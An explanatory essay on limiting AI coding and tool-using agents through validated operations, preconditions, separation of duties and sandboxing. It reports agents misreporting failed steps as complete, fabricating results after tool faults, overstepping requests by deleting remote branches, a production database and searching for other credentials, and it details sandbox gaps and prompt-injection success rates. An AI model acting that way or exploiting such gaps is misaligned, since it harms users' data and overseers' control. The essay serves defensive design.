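# Constraining autonomous agents to validated operations and preventing unsafe chains of actions

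## What agents do and how a sequence of commands goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a loop of ordinary software and issues commands to a computer. It can edit files, query databases, send messages, cancel bookings or shut down servers. One wrong command can delete data, and so can a series of commands that each look harmless. Developers respond by training models to behave better and by putting limits around them. These limits include environments that run only operations checked in advance, rules about the order of steps and which steps an instruction authorises, and independent checks on what each step did.

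### The loop

The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of the word "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and a tool is any function that the surrounding software can run for the model, such as a database query or a shell (the program that executes typed commands).

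*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as one to print a file. If the model requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request.

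The model writes text and has no direct access to the disk. Software outside the model turns some of that text into commands. Information about a command's effects also reaches the model as text, in whatever output the command returned. If that output is empty or misleading, the model's next proposal will still be based on it.

The state s of the environment consists of its files, database rows, running processes and permissions at a given moment. An action a is one tool call with its arguments. Running action a in state s returns a text o and leaves the environment in a new state s′. The effect of a is the change from s to s′. A run that starts in s₀ passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and leaves a trace, which is the ordered record (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), … of actions and returned texts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which develops a monitor for agents,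 uses nearly the same definition, with each action and the tool's reply to it sharing one position in the trace.

The model chooses its actions based on the trace, but the trace may not accurately reflect the state, which is where harm happens. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which presents a rule-checking system called Agent-C, gives the example of a customer who wants to modify an order. The trace may not contain enough information to tell whether the order can still be modified, so Agent-C looks up that part of the state directly, assuming that no other process is changing it at the time. In long runs, the model may not have the full trace either. When a conversation exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing what happened.

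### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and, according to Slashdot, does not call himself a developer. The account of what happened comes from him. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and qualifies its claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout.

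Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files into a new folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent replied that it could not rename the folder while working inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

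What came next depends on a quirk of the Windows command `move`, which does two different jobs. If the target is an existing folder, the file goes into that folder. If it is not, the command renames the file to the target's name, as the reference page tldr's *move* sets out. With three files and a target called "new", Gupta's explanation runs like this:

| Action | Command | Actual state afterwards | State the agent acted on |
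|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | "work" holds a.txt, b.txt and c.txt | the same |
| a₁ | create folder "new" | no change, so s₁ = s₀ | "new" exists and is empty |
| a₂ | move a.txt to "new" | "new" is a file with the contents of a.txt | a.txt is in the folder "new" |
| a₃ | move b.txt to "new" | "new" has the contents of b.txt; those of a.txt are gone | a.txt and b.txt are in "new" |
| a₄ | move c.txt to "new" | "new" has the contents of c.txt; those of b.txt are gone | all three files are in "new" |

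Only c survives, under the wrong name. In *Remediation*, a commentary based on the transcript, the engineer Vanlightly adds that the agent then listed the source folder, found no files there and declared this stage of the work complete. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. The agent tried to retrieve the files from a folder that had never existed, and finally apologized, writing in part, "I have lost your data."

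Readers of Gupta's post questioned the overwriting story on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One quoted Gupta's own disclaimer that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Another objected that a `move` of many files at once to a single file name aborts with an error. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file under the new name, but the directory listing showed none. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` also asks for confirmation by default before it overwrites a file. It does not ask when a batch script runs it, and one commenter suggested that the agent may have issued its commands that way. The table is therefore best read as a model of how such a loss can happen, and may not describe what happened on Gupta's disk. The objections do not cast doubt on Gupta's report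 that the agent kept issuing commands that needed a folder without ever confirming that the folder existed.

One question in this case is whether the operation was valid in the state where it ran. "Move b.txt to new" works as intended when "new" is a folder but is destructive when "new" is a file, and the wording is the same in both cases. Another question is whether the next step was warranted. Gupta had asked for the files to go into a folder. Once the folder failed to appear, his request no longer justified moving anything, and the sensible next step was to stop or try creating the folder again.

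The agent checked the moves by looking at the source folder, but this was useless because the folder would be empty whether every move had worked or the files were gone. A read-back check, such as listing the destination, would have distinguished the two cases.

### How often agents miss a failed step

Gupta's story is one anecdote about one product. Controlled experiments have since found similar behaviour in other models.

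*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks from an established benchmark, for a total of 1,920 trials. Some trials were fault-free for comparison, and each of the others had one tool call broken partway through. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool was unavailable, and agents treated these as a problem in 91.3% of trials. Other faults let the call appear to succeed but returned an altered value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated these as a problem in 58.8% of trials. Even this figure somewhat overstates how well they detected the faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the comparison cases where nothing was wrong.

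In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on a real file system and real databases and injected faults into 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of those runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended in such an answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access. In one run, a truncated read returned only half of the rows, and the agent summed them and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

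These experiments used models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the strongest agents of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer agents. The gap between announced and unannounced failures seems more likely to persist. Truncated data was the most dangerous fault for every agent that Kaynar and colleagues tested. Even DeepSeek-V4, which made up answers least often overall, did so in 27.2% of the runs with truncated data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly finds that agents report a failure honestly when told plainly that the tool failed, and that most fabrication comes from failures that nothing in the input declares.

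It is unclear which kind of failure Gupta's agent encountered. The agent said the creation command "likely failed silently", but a model's account of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence, and the command may well have returned an error that the agent did not act on.

### Three sources of bad actions

On Gupta's account, the agent was trying to do what he asked and got the facts wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains the permission system of the company's coding agent, lists four causes of harmful commands: honest mistakes, prompt injection (instructions planted in data the agent reads), overeager behaviour, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this kind of misalignment in practice. Overeager behaviour and misalignment both originate with the agent, so they can be treated as one source,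 the agent's own initiative, which leaves three sources in all.

Most of an agent's unintentional errors are wrong beliefs about the state of the system it is working in. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's code branch for its own.

An agent adds tool output to the same prompt as the user's request, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file, and the model may follow them. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the labels work only if the model follows them.

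Initiative is harder to recognise because it looks like competent problem-solving. In one incident logged by Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent whose fallback, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, was to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

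All of these end in a tool call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* notes that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the calls it issues. A gate, which allows or blocks a call before it runs, can therefore work at that point without information about why the model proposed the call. Suppose a file tells an agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address, and the agent issues the request. Anthropic's gate is not shown the file, but it can still block the request because the user never asked for secrets to leave the machine. The same reasoning would apply if the agent had thought of sending the keys itself or had mistaken the address for an internal one.

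### What separates a constraint from training and from filtering

Training changes how often a model proposes a bad action, while an external constraint determines what happens once it has proposed one. An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, illustrates that both can matter a good deal. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average with no outside check, and none succeeded with Anthropic's checking mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% under Codex's Auto-review mode. So the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a check, while Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds. The comparison between companies calls for some caution because Anthropic paid for the evaluation and OpenAI had updated Auto-review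 shortly before Anthropic published. Anthropic's mode also scans incoming text for planted instructions, so its improvement can't be attributed entirely to checking actions.

Instructions also fall short of an external constraint, because they work only as far as the model follows them. Vanlightly recounts a complaint by Jason Lemkin, a software executive, that Replit's agent deleted his production database despite an instruction to change nothing during a code freeze. Withholding the database password works even if the model ignores its instructions. Kraishan also tried adding a line to the prompt that asked two of the models to check each tool result, but it did not improve detection.

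Text filters scan what a model reads or writes for objectionable content. A filter on the agent's messages would have found nothing to stop in Gupta's session, because the messages were polite and the damage came from file commands. Bolin similarly notes that Codex's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, while its closing message is just a notice that it has finished. Anthropic's gate removes the agent's prose before evaluating a call, so that the agent's arguments cannot sway the decision.

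The simplest gate is a person who approves each command. Claude Code can work this way, but Fortune (2026) reported that some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more on its own, partly because it saves time. An automatic gate avoids the wait, but it can use only the information available to it. Gupta had asked for his files to be moved, so a gate that compared each command with his request would have approved every move. To stop them, it would have had to check the disk.

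## What makes an operation validated

A gate that looked at the disk before each of Gupta's moves would have carried out one check out of four. An operation is validated when software outside the model has confirmed four things before running it: the operation's name is on a list of permitted operations, its arguments have the right form, the system is in the state that the operation needs, and the caller has the authority to request it. For a call to operation n with arguments x, made by caller c in state s:

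valid(n, x, s, c) = listed(n) ∧ well-formed(n, x) ∧ ready(n, x, s) ∧ granted(c, n, x)

The sign ∧ means "and", so a single failed check blocks the call.

### Deleting a volume

A volume is a virtual disk that a cloud provider keeps for a customer. Suppose an agent requests the deletion of volume X.

| Check | Condition for "delete volume X" | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "delete volume" is on the permitted list | "format disk", which nobody put on the list |
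| Arguments | X is one volume identifier in the provider's format | an empty identifier, or a pattern that matches every volume |
| State | X exists, no running machine uses it, and it has a recent backup | X is the disk of a live database |
| Authority | this caller may delete this volume | X belongs to another team |

The name and argument checks require only the text of the call. The state check requires inspecting the live system, and the authority check requires a record of what each caller may do. Because tool interfaces commonly declare the format of their arguments (the tool's schema) already, developers may be tempted to check only the text.

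Checking calls only against a tool's schema would miss most of the calls that go wrong. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent and found that 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls rested on false assumptions about their environment. Only 12.7% of these broke the tool's schema. More than 85% involved a wrong belief about files and paths or about Python modules and the names inside them. In one example, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that offered only `Env`.

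In the same paper, φ(a) is the set of conditions that action a assumes, and H(a, s) is the subset of them that are false in state s. A call is bad if H(a, s) is not empty. The paper's detector, StateMirror, works out φ(a) from the call and tests each condition with read-only lookups, in a median time of 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct and, judging from its overall score, it caught about 72% of the bad calls.

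These figures cover only calls that could not run as intended. For a deletion, those calls are harmless, because if X does not exist, the request fails and nothing is lost. A deletion that succeeds can do harm if a live database uses X or if X has no backup. The command doesn't show whether either is true, so someone who knows the system has to write these conditions down.

Computer scientists have long written such conditions as preconditions. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea to STRIPS, an early planning system that described each action by what must hold before it and what it changes. *ToolGate* (2026) uses a notation from program verification, {P} tool {Q}, where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, which must hold after the tool runs. For a tool that lists files, P requires that the current folder exist in the file system. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*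 (2026) gives an example closer to volume X. A user tells an agent to delete drafts older than 30 days, and the delete operation requires that the file exist, be more than 30 days old, belong to the user and lie inside the sandbox. The age limit comes from the user's instruction, so a precondition can also limit an agent to what the user asked for.

Authority is the hardest of the four to define, because an agent acts for somebody else. If it holds all of a user's credentials, it passes the authority check for everything the user could do, including things the user would never ask for. Developers can give the agent fewer permissions. In one set of tests, *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks calls against rules written in the proof language Lean, allowed each session to read the customer's own records and public data but not to write anything. The check would refuse an order to place a trade in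 such a session, even if the order was correctly formed.

Permission for the right operation can still be too coarse. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) compares two calls that each send a message. In the legitimate call, the user chose the recipient and an outside document supplied the body. In the attack, the document supplied both. Blocking every call with outside content would stop the legitimate message, and allowing outside content would let the attack through. No rule about the call as a whole can separate the two, so the check has to cover where each argument came from. For volume X, it has to establish whether the user typed the identifier or the agent found it in a file.

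### Permitted and forbidden lists

For the name check, developers can either list permitted operations and block everything else, or list forbidden operations and allow everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the first approach in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it (original page reprinted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017).

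A list of permitted operations tends to fail more safely than a list of forbidden ones. A mistake in a list of permitted operations tends to block something legitimate, which the person refused soon notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden ones tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose a developer protects a volume by forbidding "delete volume". An agent could still destroy the data by reformatting the disk, overwriting it or deleting the project that contains it. The developer has to think of every such route, and discovers a forgotten one when the data is gone. A developer who permits only "list volumes" and "create backup" doesn't have to anticipate these routes. If the agent needs "resize volume", the system refuses the request, and the developer can decide whether to add the operation.

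Each refusal may stop a legitimate task, and a developer tired of refusals may expand the list of validated operations until it provides little protection.

Recent gates for agents do not always follow the principle. When StateMirror cannot determine whether a condition holds, it treats the condition as met. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built gates for a simulated airline that let a call go ahead if the gate crashes. The designers wanted to avoid blocking good calls. Letting uncertain calls through is reasonable for a tool that saves coding agents wasted steps, but it is a poor choice for a gate that guards a destructive operation such as "delete volume".

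Saltzer and Schroeder also called for "complete mediation", under which the system checks every access to every object. They were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. Software that lets a user permanently approve a command raises this problem. The user may approve deleting X on Monday, when it is a scratch disk, but by Friday it may hold customer records.

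A list of names also doesn't perform the other three checks. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (RCE is remote code execution) reports that security testers have defeated lists of approved command names by using the approved commands' arguments and settings.

### The Clark-Wilson model

A permitted operation may be badly written and corrupt the data. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed this problem in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security. Military policy was mostly about who may read secrets, while businesses cared more about keeping their records correct, which security researchers call integrity. The paper prompted a workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October. The workshop aimed to make progress towards a model of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop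 on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

The model divides data into constrained data items, which are the records the system protects, and unconstrained data, which is everything else, including whatever a user types. Only transformation procedures may change a constrained item, and a responsible person must first certify that each procedure always takes the data from one valid state to another. In the usual example, from bookkeeping, a procedure that takes 100 dollars out of one account has to enter the same amount in another so that the books still balance.

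Separate integrity verification procedures check that the constrained data is valid when they run, much as an auditor compares the books with the cash in the till. They don't change anything.

Suppose a verification procedure finds the data in a valid state. If only certified procedures can change the data, and each turns every valid state into another valid state, then by induction every later state is valid, after any number of steps in any order. The argument fails if someone certified a faulty procedure or if the data changed by another route, which is a good reason to rerun the verification procedures from time to time.

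Clark and Wilson also restricted who may run each procedure. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data that the user may change with it. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. Similarly, a business can have one employee order goods, another record their arrival and a third pay the invoice, so that a fraud needs accomplices. Every procedure must also write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

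Most of this carries over to an agent's tools:

| Clark-Wilson | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Constrained data item | a volume, a customer record or a booking |
| Unconstrained data item | anything the model writes, including the arguments of its calls |
| Transformation procedure | a tool such as "delete volume" |
| Certification | people review and test the tool before the agent gets it |
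| Integrity verification procedure | a separate program that inspects the resulting data |
| Triple of user, procedure and data | a grant: this session may delete volumes in this project |
| Division of duties | the agent that requests a change cannot approve it or rewrite the tool |
| Append-only log | a trace stored where the agent cannot edit it |

The rule on unconstrained input is the most demanding for agents. A procedure that accepts such input must, for every possible value, either make a valid change or make none. Because a model can produce almost any text, and an attacker may have influenced it, developers can't test only the usual mistakes, as they might with human clerks.

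A valid state may still be one that nobody wanted, and this gap in the model matters a good deal for agents. The books still balance after a payment to the wrong supplier, and a cloud account is still consistent after the deletion of X. Certified procedures cannot catch this kind of error, so the model relies on the triples and the division of duties to catch it.

Designers of agent software have started to adopt the division of duties. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's actions) in which no party that can propose an action may also authorise it. For example, an agent may edit a build file, but a human has to approve the file before it takes effect. The approval is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels it. Agents may pass permissions to agents they start, but can never grant any to themselves.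 When one model proposes a risky call, another model, which has no tools, judges it.

Whether the second model is a suitable judge is debatable. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security standard that requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions. A judge without tools cannot carry out a bad action itself, but it is still a language model, and persuasive text might sway it too. On a strict reading of the standard, the judge's verdict could supplement an ordinary authority check but not replace it.

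### Hazardous commands at NASA

Spacecraft engineers also have to validate commands, and their rules cover the state check in more detail than Clark and Wilson's do. *Hazardous Commands*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, defines a hazardous command as one whose execution could lead to a critical or catastrophic hazard identified in the project's hazard analysis. The definition covers commands that run by accident, out of sequence or incorrectly. It also covers commands that only weaken the control of a hazard, for instance by removing an inhibit (a block that prevents a dangerous function from running).

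Under the second part of NASA's definition, an agent's action could count as hazardous even if it does no immediate damage. Deleting a backup, for example, leaves the system less protected against the next failure, but a check that looked only for immediate damage would allow it. The same goes for turning off an alarm or a log.

Software should check a hazardous command's prerequisites before running it. NASA's examples are the correct mode, the correct configuration, correct parameters that are in range, verified input, available components and the proper sequence. Before running "delete volume X", the software might check that the system is in a maintenance window (mode), that no machine has X attached (configuration) and that a backup has finished (sequence). If a prerequisite fails, the software should reject the command and alert the crew, the ground operators or the controlling software.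 It should also report when a hazardous command has run, or why it failed.

The handbook page is guidance. The binding rule is requirement SWE-134 in NASA's software engineering directive NPR 7150.2D, which took effect in March 2022 and runs until March 2027. It applies to safety-critical and mission-critical software and has twelve items. Four of them bear directly on validated operations:

- The software rejects commands received out of sequence when running them in that order can cause a hazard.
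- It performs prerequisite checks before it executes safety-critical commands.
- No single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard.
- An operator who wants to override a software function has to take at least two independent actions.

The rule's wording has been fairly stable. According to the revision history in NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements*, revision C extended the rule to mission-critical software and dropped two items about labelling safety-critical code, and revision D changed nothing. The page also gives longer guidance on each item, including a suggestion to block a command until software has confirmed every prerequisite. This guidance deserves less weight than the rule because, according to a NASA log, AI-generated text was added to the page in August 2025.

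Most of the prerequisites fit the four-part definition. Mode, configuration and available components belong to the state, while parameters, ranges and verified input belong to the arguments. Sequence is different because the software needs a record of earlier commands to check it. The examples do not include authority, which the directive covers in a separate requirement, SWE-157, on protecting spacecraft communications against unauthorised access.

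NASA's approach depends on people going through the spacecraft's commands before the mission flies, deciding which are hazardous and writing checks for them. A hazard that nobody identified gets no special check, a weakness the approach shares with a forbidden list. It works as well as it does partly because a spacecraft has a defined set of commands to review.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

An agent's developers can create the same situation by giving the model a short list of permitted actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern, the strictest of its six designs. The model translates a request in ordinary language into one or more predefined tool calls. The paper compares this to a "switch" statement, which picks one branch of a program from a fixed set. A customer service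 bot might have three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, directing the customer to the password settings page, and directing them to the payment settings page. Some actions can be templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

The pattern also never returns the results of actions to the model, which is as important for security as the menu. The model never reads the web pages or files that the actions open, so instructions planted in them can't influence it. A malicious request typed by the user can still reach the model, but it can only trigger actions on the menu.

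For the same reason, the model cannot do anything that depends on what an action finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, for example, the task of sorting the files in a Downloads folder into categories. An action-selector can start a ready-made sorting program, but it cannot look at a file and decide where it belongs. Developers must then do most of the work when they design the predefined commands, and the assistant loses much of what made a language model attractive for the job. A bot that matches requests against a list of expected ones also rejects any reasonable request its developers did not foresee.

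The model can still choose badly from the menu. If the menu includes "delete volume" with a blank for the identifier, the model can fill in the wrong volume, so the other three checks remain necessary.

The model also cannot detect that a step failed, because it sees no results. This may matter less than it seems, since Gupta's agent did see results and went wrong anyway, but each menu entry has to handle its own failures. His whole request could have been one entry, "move these files into a new folder", with code that creates the folder, checks that it exists and only then moves the files. That entry would count as a transformation procedure in Clark and Wilson's terms.

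### Why a shell permits nearly everything

At the other extreme, a developer can give the model one tool that runs any shell command. Formally this is still a permitted list with a single entry, but the tool's argument is itself a program, which can start other programs or write and run new ones. A check on the tool's name always passes, even when the argument deletes a volume, formats a disk or does anything else the machine's credentials allow. A tool that runs Python code has the same effect.

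A gate can often work out what a simple command will do by reading its text. But by Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. StateMirror, for example, parses the Python scripts that a shell command would run, but when a value cannot be determined without running the code, it omits the corresponding check.

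Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that a desktop assistant with full shell access could in principle do every task they want from it. But they expect problems even without an attacker, because the range of possible actions is so large that the model might delete many files by mistake. Asking the user to confirm each command offers limited protection, since many users cannot understand the commands and an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent.

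Narrower languages are easier to control. The same paper notes that SQL, the language of database queries, carries fewer risks of this kind than Python, and that a database can enforce its own access rights. When a job needs a shell, as software development usually does, the permitted list has to apply at a lower level, limiting which files, networks and credentials the shell can reach.

### Tools that enforce their own rules

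Even when an agent has only a few narrow tools, safety still depends on how each tool handles a call that breaks the rules. Reddy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tool, using examples from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which an agent must follow a company's written policy.

The benchmark's retail tool for cancelling an order checks that the order is still pending and that the reason given is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing. Reddy and colleagues call such a tool self-enforcing. They call the airline tool for cancelling a reservation policy-permissive, because it accepts any well-formed call and checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, depending on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, but these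 rules appear only in the model's instructions. If the model overlooks one, the cancellation goes through without an error.

Of the four checks, the airline tool covers the name, the arguments and a small part of the state, and leaves the rest to the model. A gate can add the missing checks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines this as an operation that takes any tool T and a precondition Pre and produces a new tool. The new tool accepts the same inputs and runs the same code as T, but only from states where Pre holds. T itself doesn't change, which helps when it belongs to another company.

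Reddy and colleagues did this for the airline with small functions that take the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and return "allow" or "reject". As a result, more tasks ended correctly. Similar functions added little to the retail tools, which already made the same checks themselves.

A single precondition can prevent many unauthorised writes. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that changed customer records before verifying the customer's identity in 4.3% of its write calls. Adding a gate that blocked any write before verification reduced the count to zero out of 467, with task success about the same. An earlier design, which divided the conversation into phases and restricted the tools available in each, did no better than the original agent on unauthorised writes, at 4.4%, and completed far fewer tasks.

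Whether to put a rule in the tool or in a gate depends partly on who else uses the tool. A rule in the tool applies to every caller, including human staff and other programs, while a gate checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the database can bypass it. However, a gate can apply different rules to different sessions. This is more useful for checking authority than for checking state, because a support agent and a supervisor may well have different powers over refunds, whereas a cancelled flight is cancelled for everyone.

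Someone also has to translate the policy into code. *LEANGUARD* translated the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench into 45 rules over 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two rules came out stricter than the policy, so *LEANGUARD* keeps a separate count of the calls they block. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. An instruction to be polite, for example, doesn't set a precondition for any tool call, and a gate can't check a customer's explanation for missing a flight if the database has no record of it.

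## Execution environments that run only permitted operations

When an agent needs a shell, developers can use isolation, which limits what its commands can reach. The agent may run any command, but the operating system stops the resulting processes from accessing files, network addresses or credentials outside a fixed boundary. An execution environment with such a boundary is called a sandbox.

Validation checks a call once, before it starts, using the call's text and the state of the system, while isolation checks every access the command attempts as it runs. Whichever command attempts it, an access succeeds only if it is in the set of permitted accesses, such as writing to the project folder or connecting to the package registry.

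If a gate permits the command that runs a project's tests, one of those tests may still delete a folder or open a connection that the command's text doesn't mention. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call but can't observe what happens once the call starts another process. Operating-system limits apply to a process however it started. Anthropic draws the same distinction for Claude Code, where permission rules check a command's text and the sandbox restricts the running process.

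Isolation can't replace validation, because it permits every operation inside B, including an incorrect edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. Codex has separate settings for isolation and validation. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user first.

### The reference monitor

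The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs, any of which might be hostile. Operating systems then had 100,000 instructions or more, and most of them could access all of the machine's memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could give an attacker control.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor". Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed that type of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson required the mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to test, exhaustively if necessary. It had to check the operating system's own services too, since a program could otherwise use one of them to fetch something the program could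 not fetch directly.

Today's coding agents meet these demands only in part. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in file tools, which follow permission rules. It also doesn't cover helper programs such as hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events), which have the user's full access. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without approval. Administrators can close both gaps with settings. Codex's sandbox comes closer to being "always invoked". OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes it as on in the default permissions mode and covering built-in file operations as well as commands.

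Claude Code and Codex both protect their settings, since a command that could edit them could widen the agent's permissions for the next run. Claude Code blocks such edits even inside the working folder and even when the settings file is listed as writable. Codex makes its settings folder read-only.

Files that other programs will run later are harder to protect. *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for the code editor Zed, gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious script to a project's build file. The next time the user builds the project, the script runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The sandbox cannot simply forbid edits to build files, because they are part of ordinary development.

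Of Anderson's requirements, small size is the furthest from being met. Both sandboxes rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce their limits, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Adding a newer layer between the model and the machine does not solve this problem. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host application authorises, and states that the runtime provides no formal safety guarantees.

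### The boundary, resource by resource

| Resource | Claude Code's shell sandbox, once on | Codex on the user's machine, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and can read almost everything | Commands can write to the workspace and temporary folders, but not to the project's Git history |
| Network | No direct route; a proxy (a program that relays traffic) admits only approved hosts | Off; the user can turn it on and restrict it to listed hosts |
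| Processes | Child processes inherit the limits | The same |
| Credentials | Readable unless the user lists them as protected | The user can block reads of chosen files |

Claude Code has wide read access, including to files that hold passwords and keys. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project as well, although a sandbox often needs a few outside files to reproduce the developer's usual setup.

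File and network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read a private key still needs a connection to leak it. But even without a connection, an agent that can write anywhere on the disk could plant code in a startup file, which would later run with the user's network access.

A list of approved hosts is a rather coarse control. If a developer approves github.com so that the agent can download a library, the agent can also upload secrets to a repository there. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies and, by default, does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may therefore be able to disguise where its traffic is going.

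A sandboxed command can't start an unrestricted program, because the processes it starts inherit its limits, but it might get around those limits by sending requests to an unrestricted program that is already running. Programs on the same machine often communicate through channels called Unix sockets. Access to the socket of Docker, which manages containers, effectively gives access to the whole machine. Zed blocks Unix sockets for sandboxed commands, while Claude Code on Linux needs an optional filter to do so.

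### Refusing an operation or removing it

Both agents can apply the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended to network access. Once a user turns on Codex's network proxy, it blocks every outside host that the user has not allowed, and deny rules override allow rules. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy that OpenAI uses for its own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

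These proxies refuse operations that the environment still supports, so someone can grant an exception. Developers can also remove an operation from the environment, which leaves nothing to grant. Claude Code does both on Linux. It runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace, a private set of network connections, with no way out except through the proxy. If a program asks the proxy for an unapproved host, the proxy refuses the request or the user gets a prompt. A database driver that ignores the proxy can't connect, even if its host is approved.

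Removal is usually safer than refusal. It applies to every program, whatever its name, and leaves no prompt for a tired user to accept. Its main disadvantage is that the resulting error can mislead the agent. The database driver reports that the network is unreachable, and an agent may waste many steps trying to repair what looks like a fault. With a refusal, Claude Code can name the blocked host in the command's result, so the agent knows why the connection failed.

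A refusal that users can override also gets weaker as exceptions accumulate. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, NVIDIA is wary of relying on an earlier decision, and argues that software should never remember an approval for an action that breaks the boundary. Claude Code and Zed let users save approvals for hosts. This spares users repeated prompts and may lead them to read the remaining ones more carefully, so neither policy is clearly better for everyday work.

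### Keeping secrets outside

Removal works especially well for credentials, because an agent can't leak a password that was never in its environment. The difficulty is that many commands need one to work. Claude Code can "mask" a credential to get around this:

1. The command receives a placeholder in place of the real key.
2. It sends a request containing the placeholder.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the request is going to a host approved for that key.
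4. The proxy swaps in the real key and forwards the request.

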